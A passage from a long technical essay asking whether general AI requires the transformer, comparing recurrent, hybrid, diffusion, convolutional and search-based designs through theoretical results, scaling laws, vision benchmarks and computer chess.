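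A model can also carry out these steps internally, without writing them in words. A looped transformer sends its internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly before it produces any text. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such a network can do every deterministic computation that written steps allow, in the same number of rounds. So hard tracking problems require enough steps in sequence, but a model can perform those steps in more than one way.

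### Recurrent designs that escape the limit

A recurrent network seems made for this kind of work, since it updates a memory at every token. But many recent ones have the same one-pass limit as the transformer. State-space models, a family that includes S4 and Mamba, update their memory by a linear rule:

*h*(*t*) = *A*(*t*)·*h*(*t*−1) + *B*(*t*)·*x*(*t*)

In Mamba the matrix *A*(*t*) is diagonal, so it multiplies each slot of the memory by its own number and moves nothing between slots. The order of these multiplications doesn't affect their product, which a fixed-depth circuit can compute. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal used this to prove that Mamba's single pass stays within TC⁰, and proved the same for S4, which applies one fixed matrix at every step. When they let the whole matrix depend on the input, a single layer learned to track the five objects.

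A full matrix takes a lot of computation, so newer designs add a small correction to a diagonal one. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* that their design can track five shuffled objects in one layer. They trained language models of this type with up to 2.9 billion parameters, but allowed only part of the possible range of negative eigenvalues (which let an update reverse the sign of something in memory) because the full range made training unstable. The proof therefore applies to a somewhat less restricted network than the ones they trained.

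*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) makes the power of the memory adjustable by letting the network apply several reflections per token. Swapping two objects is mathematically a reflection, like exchanging left and right in a mirror. With *k* reflections per token, one layer can handle any rearrangement of *k* + 1 objects, so five objects need four reflections. The running time of the recurrence rises in proportion to *k*.

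These abilities also show up on program code. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) tested whether networks could work out the current values of variables from records of Python sessions. A linear recurrent network that could use negative eigenvalues learned the task even when the records rarely revealed the variables' values, while transformers failed even when the records revealed them often. Linear recurrent networks are also limited, because keeping exact track of events that are partly hidden or random requires a nonlinear update.

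Networks with nonlinear updates are older and fell out of favour partly because they must process a sequence one token at a time. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that these networks did poorly at language mostly because their memories were small. Their own nonlinear design has a much larger memory and perfectly tracked three objects as they were shuffled, even in sequences longer than any in training. It still cannot process a sequence in parallel, so they suggest using such layers sparingly.

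Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, compare what each type can do with how long it takes on ideal parallel hardware, for sequences of 64,000 to a million tokens. They also trained the networks on two test problems:

| Design | Parallel running time (transformer = 1) | Learned to multiply a chain of matrices | Learned to tell whether two points in a graph are connected |
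|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Mamba | about 1 | no | no |
| Linear with correction (DeltaNet, RWKV-7) | about 3 | yes | no |
| Nonlinear recurrent | 16 to 20 | yes | yes |

The times are theoretical estimates and may differ on real chips. But they fit the suggestion in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Parallel training makes very large models affordable, so a company that wants deeper computation in each pass has to give up some of that saving. Researchers can only find out how efficiently these designs learn language by measuring it.

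### Copying and the size of memory

Recurrent networks have a different weakness, their fixed memory. Suppose a network reads 10,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and then has to repeat them. Each token carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so the whole text carries about 156,000 bits. A memory of *m* bits has only 2*ᵐ* possible states, and everything the network writes after reading depends only on that state. It can therefore copy at most 2*ᵐ* of the possible texts. With 100,000 bits of memory, the chance of copying a random text is at most 2⁻⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰.

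In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved this for every network with a fixed memory, whatever its update rule or number of parameters. Their proof, unlike those of the TC⁰ results, doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture. They also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long random texts. At each step, it finds the last few tokens it has written in the original text and writes the token that follows them there. This fails only if the same run of tokens occurs twice in the original, and for the 10,000-token text the chance that any run of three tokens repeats is less than one in a million. To copy this way, the transformer needs a memory that grows with the text.

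The bound is weaker in practice than it looks, because 156,000 bits is only about 20 kilobytes. Each recurrent head in RWKV-7 has a memory of 64 × 64 numbers, so at 16 bits per number three heads would have enough room. But here, too, training has achieved much less than the theorem allows. Jelassi and colleagues trained networks of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 random letters, which carry only about 1,400 bits, and Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. When they trained networks on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

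### No free lunch, and an ideal agent

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for machine learning in 1996, as a reason to design a special learner for each kind of problem. Suppose a learner has to label inputs "yes" or "no", and every possible labelling is equally likely. Then every learner averages 50% accuracy on inputs it has not seen. For example, if there are eight inputs and the learner has seen the labels of six, the other two could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no, all equally likely, so any guess gets one of the two right on average.

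A transformer, a perceptron and coin flips therefore perform equally well, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them. It does show that a learner needs some inductive bias that suits its problems. To turn this into an argument for one architecture, someone would have to show that real-world problems suit only that architecture.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A very short program can output a million zeros, but almost certainly none can reproduce the results of a million coin flips. At most about one string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more, whereas real datasets usually compress well.

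They also found that networks tend to prefer simple patterns. Convolutional networks designed for vision learned useful patterns from tables of airline-delay and click data that had been rearranged into images. Even untrained language models with random weights favored simple sequences. This is decent evidence against needing a different design for every subject. It doesn't show that the bias of today's networks toward simplicity is good enough for general AI. But because such different networks share this bias, the findings give little support to the idea that only one architecture could have it.

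AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the extreme case of a preference for simplicity. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives a program of *l* bits a weight of 2 to the power of −*l*, so shorter programs count for more. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward under these weights.

No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation never finishes. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs of up to *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps, but it needs about *t* × 2*ˡ* steps for every decision. If *l* is 100, that is about 10³⁰ times *t*. AIXI specifies how an ideal agent would behave, but not how to build one that needs a practical amount of computation. Any machine that chose the same actions would meet the definition, however it was built.

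### Limits that remain with a scratchpad and tools

The depth limit and the copying bound both apply to a network without a harness. A model with a harness can write a five-line program that carries out a million swaps and have a computer run it. A recurrent network can copy a long text by issuing a copy command, or by rereading the text a few words at a time if the harness allows it. The theorems do support a functional requirement that a general system have some way to take many steps in sequence and a memory that can grow with the task. Attention, recurrence, loops and files can each meet part of this requirement.

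Other limits remain under any harness. No program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, and some problems take so many steps that no computer will ever finish them. The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to a learner with tools. But these limits hold for every architecture, so they cannot show that general AI needs a particular one.

Long chains of steps also have to be reliable. If a model makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 on average and never checks its work, it has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. Running code avoids this problem for tasks that the model can turn into a program, though the model still has to write the program correctly.

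The one-pass limits matter most when a system must act quickly. The robot cook has time for only a few passes, so a recurrent layer that tracks the scene as it changes could be worth the extra resources it needs.

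## Did other architectures match the transformer at language?

Researchers compare other architectures with the transformer by training them on the same text and measuring how well they predict text they have not seen. Some have done far worse than the transformer, and a few now do slightly better. Researchers run these tests because a theorem about what a network can represent doesn't show how much training the network needs to learn a language.

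### The LSTM falls further behind as compute grows

The strongest evidence that architecture matters concerns the LSTM (long short-term memory), the recurrent network that dominated language processing before the transformer. It has learned gates that control how much of its memory it keeps, overwrites and passes on at each token. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They then fitted a scaling law to the best results at each amount of compute. After they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error that no amount of compute removes, the fits were:

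- Modern transformer: 86.2·*C*^−0.093
- Transformer with 2017-style parts: 74.9·*C*^−0.089
- LSTM: 39.7·*C*^−0.067

The LSTM has the smallest exponent, so its error falls most slowly as compute grows. It needed 7.9 times the modern transformer's compute to reduce the removable error to 3.4, and 29 times to reduce it to 2.5. To match the transformer's error, the LSTM's compute has to grow as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the ratio between them by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a gap of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels, somewhat above two earlier estimates of 60 times and 20 to 50 times.

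These experiments were small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, the largest LSTM had about 20 million, and the final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. The main comparison used only single-layer LSTMs, but two-layer versions did worse at every size. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs and acknowledge that heavier tuning might narrow the gap. But the training sequences were only 128 tokens long, which probably helped the LSTMs because they didn't have to retain information for long.

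The projected figure of 77 is much less certain than the measured figure of 29. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times from all innovations between 2012 and 2023, but when they changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Still, only a large error would reverse the trend.

Changes to the transformer since 2017 look minor by comparison. The 2017-style version had an older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule, but its exponent was almost the same as the modern version's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post, guesses that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, add up to less than a factor of ten. The post relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, and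 its author disclaims any expertise, so it adds little independent support.

One later change, the mixture-of-experts design, may be an exception. It splits the small network in each layer into many "experts" and uses only a few for each token. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this design and used an estimate of a twofold gain from other studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one paper that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both papers the gain keeps growing with compute, so the two estimates disagree badly. If either is roughly right, changes inside the transformer have mattered more than the four that Gundlach and colleagues reversed.

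If the trend holds, a one-layer LSTM is impractical at the size of today's models. This finding covers one old recurrent network, and a better one might do as well as the transformer.

### A modernised recurrent network

xLSTM is an attempt to build one. The version that researchers have scaled up stores its past in a grid of numbers, *S*, and updates it at each token roughly as follows:

*S*(*t*) = *f*(*t*)·*S*(*t*−1) + *i*(*t*)·*v*(*t*)*k*(*t*)ᵀ

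As in attention, the network computes a key *k* and a value *v* for each token. The gate *f* fades the old memory, and the gate *i* sets how strongly to write the new pair. The network reads from the memory by multiplying the grid by a query. This update lets chips work on many tokens in parallel during training, unlike the old LSTM's nonlinear update.

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared xLSTM with a standard transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 2. They trained 672 networks with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, on between 2 billion and 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM had the lower error at every compute budget they tested, across almost five orders of magnitude. So xLSTM did not show the LSTM's trend of falling behind at larger scales, even in networks up to several hundred times larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues.

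The reason seems to be that xLSTM needs less compute per parameter. When Beck and colleagues picked the best network size for each amount of compute, both designs fell close to a single line relating error to size. An xLSTM network was therefore about as good as a transformer with the same number of parameters, but the same compute could train a larger xLSTM because none went on attention. The advantage should depend on the length of the text. Most runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, and as Beck and colleagues lengthened the sequences, the best transformer size for a given amount of compute shrank considerably while the best xLSTM size barely changed. xLSTM was also faster in use, producing its first token 30 to 50% sooner than a transformer of the same size when given a prompt of 16,000 tokens.

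This result warrants some caution. Three of the five authors list an affiliation with NXAI, the company behind xLSTM. Beck and colleagues trained both designs with a recipe adapted from xLSTM's own, which may have suited the transformer less well. Their transformer was probably not badly handicapped, since it reproduced a scaling exponent that an independent group had found, but it was a plain one, with no mixture of experts. The comparison also covered only prediction error, not performance on other tasks.

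The result fits the essayist Gwern Branwen's long-held view that transformers are nothing special. Gwern regards them as better-optimised recurrent networks, and argues that deep networks fail in many different ways but the successful ones are much alike. Once a design passes signals through its layers without letting them explode or die out, Gwern thinks, its peculiarities stop mattering at a fairly modest scale. But Gwern also expects that vastly better designs exist, and has argued that the recurrent networks of the 2010s would have hit a plateau if nobody had invented the transformer. These positions are compatible if the old LSTM failed to pass its signals well and xLSTM succeeds. It may also matter that xLSTM takes a lot from the transformer, including keys, values, queries and the small network that processes each position between the memory layers.

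### Low error can hide poor recall

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found a large exception to the idea that networks with the same error have much the same abilities, whatever their design. The study trained 64 language models from scratch with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, nearly all of them on a trillion tokens. Some were transformers, and the others came from three families of recurrent network with linear updates: Mamba2, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. The study did not include xLSTM, but xLSTM stores information about past input in the same kind of fixed-size grid.

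At 8 billion parameters, every recurrent model predicted Wikipedia text better than the plain transformer did. Allen-Zhu then gave the models a very easy test of recall. The input contained five sentences of the form "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]", with unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and the model had to give the first person's year. Guessing among the five years would score 20%. The 8-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

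| Unrelated text | Recurrent models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% or more | 99.1% or more |
| 500 tokens | 94.9 to 98.2% | 99.5% or more |
| 2,000 tokens | 68.2% at best | over 97% |
| 4,000 tokens | 50.2% at best | 94.6% for the better one |

Standard benchmark scores can be misleading about how well a network recalls facts. A Gated DeltaNet model averaged 67.9 on 13 standard benchmarks, and a transformer averaged 67.1. But with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the Gated DeltaNet model recalled a birth year 68.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the transformer.

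Allen-Zhu suggests that the recurrent networks have trouble learning to keep the names and years in memory while they read other text, which they must do because the question comes last. A transformer doesn't have to learn this, because it keeps every token available. A fixed memory also limits how much a recurrent network can copy, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because five names and five years take up very little room. The recurrent models did improve with size, and Allen-Zhu does not rule out that much longer training or better data would close the gap on texts of up to a few thousand tokens.

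A popular test of recall misses the recurrent models' weakness. It hides one odd sentence, about a "special magic number", in a long text, and the models found it almost every time. The sentence is easy to remember because it stands out from its surroundings, unlike a birth year in a biography.

Allen-Zhu also found that a small component, the Canon layer, can account for apparent differences between architectures. Canon layers add to each token's vector a weighted sum of its own values and those of the three tokens before it, and they increase the number of parameters by less than 0.2%. The recurrent models already had a simple version of this at one point in each layer, while the plain transformer had none. With Canon layers, the 8-billion-parameter transformer predicted Wikipedia text as well as the best recurrent model, so its earlier deficit probably had little to do with attention.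 Without Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet, which corrects what is already in memory before writing to it, beat gated linear attention, which simply adds new information. With them, the two came within 0.3 points of each other on the standard benchmarks, so the correction rule was not the main reason for the earlier gap.

These findings make the xLSTM result harder to interpret. Lower error at equal compute is a real advantage, but the error barely rises when a model forgets a plain fact from five pages earlier, which is a serious fault in a general assistant. The recurrent models were slower to learn to recall such facts, but nothing in these results shows that they cannot learn it.

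### Hybrids, and a company that went back

Attention is good at recall and recurrence handles long texts efficiently, so many developers now combine them. *Olmo Hybrid* lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear and Nvidia's Nemotron-H among the released models of this kind. For a text of 32,000 tokens, an ordinary attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model stores 512 megabytes, while the recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about one megabyte.

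The Olmo Hybrid paper also compares a 7-billion-parameter hybrid, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size with a nearly identical training recipe. The hybrid matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, and matched its prediction error with 35% fewer. After a second stage of training, the hybrid led in every area of the main test suite but did slightly worse on two of the four additional held-out tests.

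In their smaller experiments, the researchers fitted a scaling law with separate terms for model size and data, and the exponents for the hybrid and the transformer were statistically indistinguishable. When they fixed both exponents at 0.22, the coefficient on the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. If nothing else differed, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times, as much data to do equally well. In the researchers' projections, which also allow for the other differences between the fitted laws, the saving grows from about 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to about 1.9 times at 70 billion, a size far beyond any in these experiments. Such a saving is worth a lot of money to a company, but a transformer could make up the difference with roughly twice the budget, so the results are far from showing that recurrence is necessary.

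It is not clear why the hybrid learns faster. Its designers chose a recurrent layer that can keep track of a changing state, which attention does poorly in one pass, and they argue on theoretical grounds that this ability should let the model learn from less data. But a version whose recurrent layers lacked the feature thought to provide this ability scaled about equally well. The designers acknowledge that this result may conflict with their theory.

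In *MiniMax-01* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax concluded that pure linear attention, a type of recurrent layer, was unsuitable for language models because it could not retrieve information, but that a hybrid surpassed full attention at retrieval. It then released *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a hybrid reasoning model with 456 billion parameters. For its M2 models, it returned to full attention in every layer.

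*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives two reasons for MiniMax's return to full attention after building hybrids that also used linear attention. First, the hybrids had seemed to match full attention on standard benchmarks, but at a larger scale they were clearly worse at reasoning that has to connect several facts. The tests MiniMax had used to compare designs were too easy to reveal this in advance. Second, software for linear attention was less mature. For example, it lacked built-in support for reusing work already done on a shared opening text, and it was sensitive to storing numbers at low precision.

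MiniMax also tried a form of attention that needs less computation because some layers can use only a limited window of earlier text. In one comparison, the scores on MMLU were 85.6 with windows and 85.5 without. On a task of finding the most common words in a text of 128,000 tokens, the windowed model scored 72 and the one with full attention scored 90. Three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3 also used such windows. The hybrid beat Olmo 3 by 76.9 to 70.9 on retrieval from 64,000 tokens when the researchers extended both models in the same way, but a transformer with full attention in every layer might have scored higher than Olmo 3 did.

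MiniMax's decision is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, since the company had to ship a product and its hybrids used a different kind of linear attention from Olmo's Gated DeltaNet. The two cases are compatible, though. Hybrids can match or beat moderate-sized transformers on most tests, but it is unsettled whether they keep up on long, complicated tasks in the largest models. Every hybrid named here keeps some attention, and Allen-Zhu expects this to be necessary until recurrent layers get better at recall.

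### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked positions over several passes, rather than from left to right. An influential earlier study found that they needed about 16 times the training compute of a left-to-right model to reach the same error. Wang, He and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (October 2026), using about 1,700 models and training budgets of up to 10²⁰ operations.

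Part of the gap came from how researchers scored the models. A left-to-right model gives an exact probability for a text, but a diffusion model can fill in the same text in many orders. Earlier studies averaged over random orders, which gives only an upper limit on the error. In practice, the models usually fill in the position with the most confident prediction first. When Wang and colleagues scored the same networks in that order, the multiple fell from 17.8 to 12.8.

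The rest of the reduction came from changes to the model. In block diffusion, the model divides the text into short blocks, writes them from left to right, and fills in masked positions only within the current block. Wang and colleagues also tried splitting the network into an encoder, which processes the finished text, and a decoder, which fills in the new block.

| Diffusion model | Training compute needed (left-to-right model = 1) |
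|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored over random orders | 17.8 |
| Whole text at once, scored in the order of use | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, split network | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, split network | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, split network | 3.0 |

The figure of 12.8 comes from two fitted laws that relate error to compute, *C*, measured in operations. The error was 40.95·*C*^−0.0618 for the left-to-right model and 57.87·*C*^−0.0659 for the diffusion model that worked on the whole text at once. At 10²⁰ operations, the second law gives an error of about 2.78. The first law gives the same error at about 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. Dividing 10²⁰ by that number gives about 12.7, and rounding in the published coefficients explains the small difference.

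The two laws have similar exponents, with the diffusion model's slightly larger. Its penalty should therefore hold steady or shrink a little with scale, whereas the LSTM's grew. Wang and colleagues checked this by training a few split-network models with three times their largest regular budget. The gap in error between these models and the left-to-right model almost exactly matched the laws' prediction. The team used one random seed and one set of training hyperparameters, and their laws have no term for irreducible error, so they treat the exponents as reliable only near the budgets they tested.

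The lowest multiples are weaker evidence for the rival approach, because they come from block diffusion, which becomes more like left-to-right writing as its blocks shrink. With blocks of one token, the two would be the same. The drop from 7.8 to 3.0 looks partly like evidence that writing in order helps a model learn language, which is roughly how Wang and colleagues interpret the benefit of blocks.

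All the models in this study, both diffusion and left-to-right, were Llama-style transformers, and only the split network changed the architecture. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether general AI needs the transformer.

A company might accept three or even eight times the training cost for a model that generates text faster. Wang and colleagues cite open diffusion models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as comparable left-to-right models, and commercial ones whose makers report up to ten times. They also cite two studies in which diffusion models eventually overtook left-to-right models when training text was scarce and both were trained on it many times. This advantage could become important if good text runs short.

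Commercial diffusion language models now perform respectably but are not among the best. Inception, which builds them, released a preview of Mercury 3 in October 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 88.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2, two sets of visual puzzles. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 89.0% and 61.3% in the same month. On the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, Mercury scored 0.17% and Haiku 2.82%, while the leading models scored above 95%. Mercury's score on the games is not a reason to fault diffusion, because Meta's Muse Spark Open also scored low, at 0.42%, and the harness can change scores on these games a great deal. The listings don't give each model's size or training compute, so they show what a diffusion model has achieved but not the resources it required.

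### The hardware lottery

Nobody has published a test of a pure recurrent network, or any other design without attention, at the scale of the leading models. The computer scientist Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* offers a reason why such tests are rare: a research idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks were once held back in this way. Their main training method was well known by the 1980s, but they did not become widely used until researchers began to run them on graphics chips, which were developed for video games. Hooker gives the example of a network that learned to recognise cats in 2012 using 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later, researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

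Graphics chips work most efficiently when they multiply large matrices, and training a transformer consists mostly of that. A network that has to finish one token before it starts the next leaves much of the chip idle. The transformer's advantage then grows, because engineers write the fastest software for the design that everyone uses, and chip makers improve whatever that software needs. MiniMax ran into this problem and complained that the software for linear attention was immature.

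The hardware lottery cannot explain everything, though. Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations rather than hours on a chip, so slow hardware did not cause the LSTM's deficit in their experiments. At most, the hardware might have discouraged people from finding better ways to train large LSTMs. Current chips can also favour a rival. When a left-to-right model writes one token at a time, an Nvidia H100 spends most of its time fetching the model's numbers from memory. According to Wang and colleagues, to be fully busy the chip needs to do roughly 300 operations for each byte it fetches. A diffusion model gets much closer to that level by filling in a block of 8 to 32 tokens in parallel, which is why Wang and colleagues chose those block sizes.

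Cost is a further obstacle, whatever the chip. Each of Allen-Zhu's largest runs cost roughly $100,000, for models far smaller than the leading ones. Cheaper experiments may not settle much. In earlier work with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Allen-Zhu found that random variation between runs hid most differences between carefully tuned designs. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some designs do worse than the transformer at small scale but would overtake it at large scale. A company that dropped designs after they lost in small, cheap tests would miss these.

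Forethought is more optimistic, because a design whose advantage grows with scale becomes easier to notice as everyone's budgets grow. At today's budgets, even a clumsy first version of the transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so somebody would probably have discovered it eventually. The argument is sensible, but it depends on somebody training the rival at a large enough scale. A company that already has a good transformer, and years of software written for it, has little reason to be the first to do that.

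## Did rival designs reach the same results in vision, games, protein folding and mathematics?

Outside language, rival designs have competed at or near the largest scale of their time. The leading systems in image recognition, chess, protein folding and mathematics each had a part that many people thought was essential, but rivals without it often matched or nearly matched them. Several of those rivals learned from the system they were catching up with, so their scores are weaker evidence than they seem.

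### Image recognition

For most of the 2010s, the best image-recognition systems were convolutional networks, whose sliding windows build in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) dropped most of this structure. Its vision transformer cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches, turns each patch into a vector and processes the vectors like the tokens of a sentence. When training starts, the network has no information about which patches are neighbours.

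The largest vision transformer tested scored 88.55% on ImageNet, a test of naming the object in a photograph, after training on about 300 million other labelled images. A large convolutional network trained on the same images scored 87.54% and took about four times as much computing. In a more controlled comparison across several sizes, vision transformers needed between a quarter and half as much computing as ResNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2015.

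The transformer needed more data because it had a weaker inductive bias. With 9 million training images, a small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute, but with 90 million or more it did better. From the larger datasets, it learned some of what is built into a convolutional network. Neighbouring patches had similar position vectors, and some attention heads in the early layers drew only on nearby patches, much as a convolutional window does.

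Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, then removed attention as well. Their Mixer alternates between two plain networks, one that combines the numbers within each patch and one that combines the same number across all patches. They list these ImageNet scores for the three designs:

| Design | Trained on ImageNet alone (1.3 million images) | First trained on about 300 million images |
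|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (NFNet) | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| Vision transformer | 79.7% | 88.6% |
| MLP-Mixer | 76.4% | 87.9% |

The networks differ in size and training method, so only the broad pattern is reliable. The convolutional network led the Mixer by ten points on the small dataset but by little more than one on the large dataset. When trained on the small dataset, the Mixer fitted its training images about as well as the transformer did but performed worse on new images, so it had learned patterns that held only in the training set. Larger versions of the Mixer and the transformer did even worse on the small dataset.

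Tolstikhin and colleagues also scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way before training. This kept all the information but destroyed the neighbourhoods that convolution relies on. The ResNet's accuracy fell by about 75% and the Mixer's by about 45%. When the scrambling only reordered the patches and the pixels inside each patch, the Mixer's accuracy did not change.

By then many researchers believed that convolutional networks could not match transformers on very large datasets. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested this by training NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images, changing only simple settings such as the learning rate. A core hour in the table is one hour of use of one Google TPU-v4 core.

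| Network | Kind | Core hours of training | ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% (90.4% with extra image variation) |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Smith and colleagues took the transformers' scores from other papers, which used a slightly smaller dataset, and estimated the hours those models would need on the newer chip. They acknowledge that NFNets suit that chip and do less well on others. Because of these weaknesses, the comparison could miss a modest difference in efficiency, but hardly a large one.

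The earlier two- to fourfold advantage probably came from the choice of network for comparison. Smith and colleagues complain that papers on vision transformers usually compare them with the original ResNet, even though NFNets appeared at about the same time as the first vision transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had already found that a modernised convolutional network did as well as transformers of similar size, or better. *CoAtNet* (2021), which combines convolution and attention, also did well, reaching 90.88%.

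So neither convolution nor attention is necessary for classifying photographs, and with enough data the choice between them matters little. But classification is a narrow skill. A general AI would need to handle several kinds of input, and Smith and colleagues note that transformers may still have a practical advantage there because similar parts can process all of them.

### Chess

Two very different designs have led computer chess for years. Stockfish searches through sequences of moves, assuming that each side picks its best option, and skips branches that cannot affect the choice. It evaluates the positions it reaches with a small, very fast neural network. Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware, according to its release notes. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of DeepMind's AlphaZero, searches far fewer positions with a much larger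 network. That network estimates who is winning and which moves are worth examining, and the search extends the most promising lines.

Stockfish is usually slightly ahead of Leela. In the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, it beat Leela with 36 wins, 43 draws and 21 losses, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. That is a score of 57.5 to 42.5, or a lead of roughly 50 points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. Leela has also won major events. It beat Stockfish 106–94 in a 2020 match, as Doggers reported in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*. *Chessformer* (2026) describes several elite tournaments that newer versions of Leela won against fields that included Stockfish.

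An exactly fair match is hard to define because Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela needs a graphics chip, so rating lists differ on the gap between them. One list put Stockfish 208 points ahead in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). In September, a list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, had them only 13 points apart, within the margin of error, as Banks reported in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*.

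The two designs also have different weaknesses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a losing position, built a fortress, a setup that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated its own position as easily winning. One of the paper's networks identified the position as a probable draw without any search.

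But Stockfish's success depended partly on Leela. The developers of Stockfish 14 trained its network partly on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they used a strong Leela network to rescore all of its hundreds of billions of training positions. Leela's large network evidently learned something that a small, fast one can use, but nobody knows whether the small one would have become as strong without Leela's help.

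Both designs search, so comparing them does not test whether search is necessary. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion examples. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict these estimates. To play, the program picks the legal move with the best prediction, without looking at the opponent's replies.

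The program earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site its rating was only 2299. They suggest three reasons for the difference:

- People resign in hopeless positions and programs don't, so against programs it had to finish off games it was winning, which it did badly.
- People and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.
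- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, and programs may punish them more severely.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a later study of chess without search, calls such networks "master" level because "grandmaster" seems to go beyond the evidence. Ruoss and colleagues also used Stockfish when their program's five best moves all seemed more than 99% certain to win. Stockfish confirmed this and chose among the moves, because otherwise the program sometimes switched between different winning plans.

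They also ran a tournament between programs:

| Program | Search per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's transformer | None beyond its own legal moves | 2299 |
| Leela's network alone | None beyond its own legal moves | 2418 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds | 2935 |

The transformer trailed Stockfish by 636 rating points, so it should score between two and three points in a hundred games. Stockfish and Leela were also playing well below full strength, since championship games allow much longer searches. Going without search saved the transformer little time. On the same kind of chip, it took 57 milliseconds per move on average, while Leela with 400 simulations took 116. That search improved Leela's play far more than the transformer's size improved its play.

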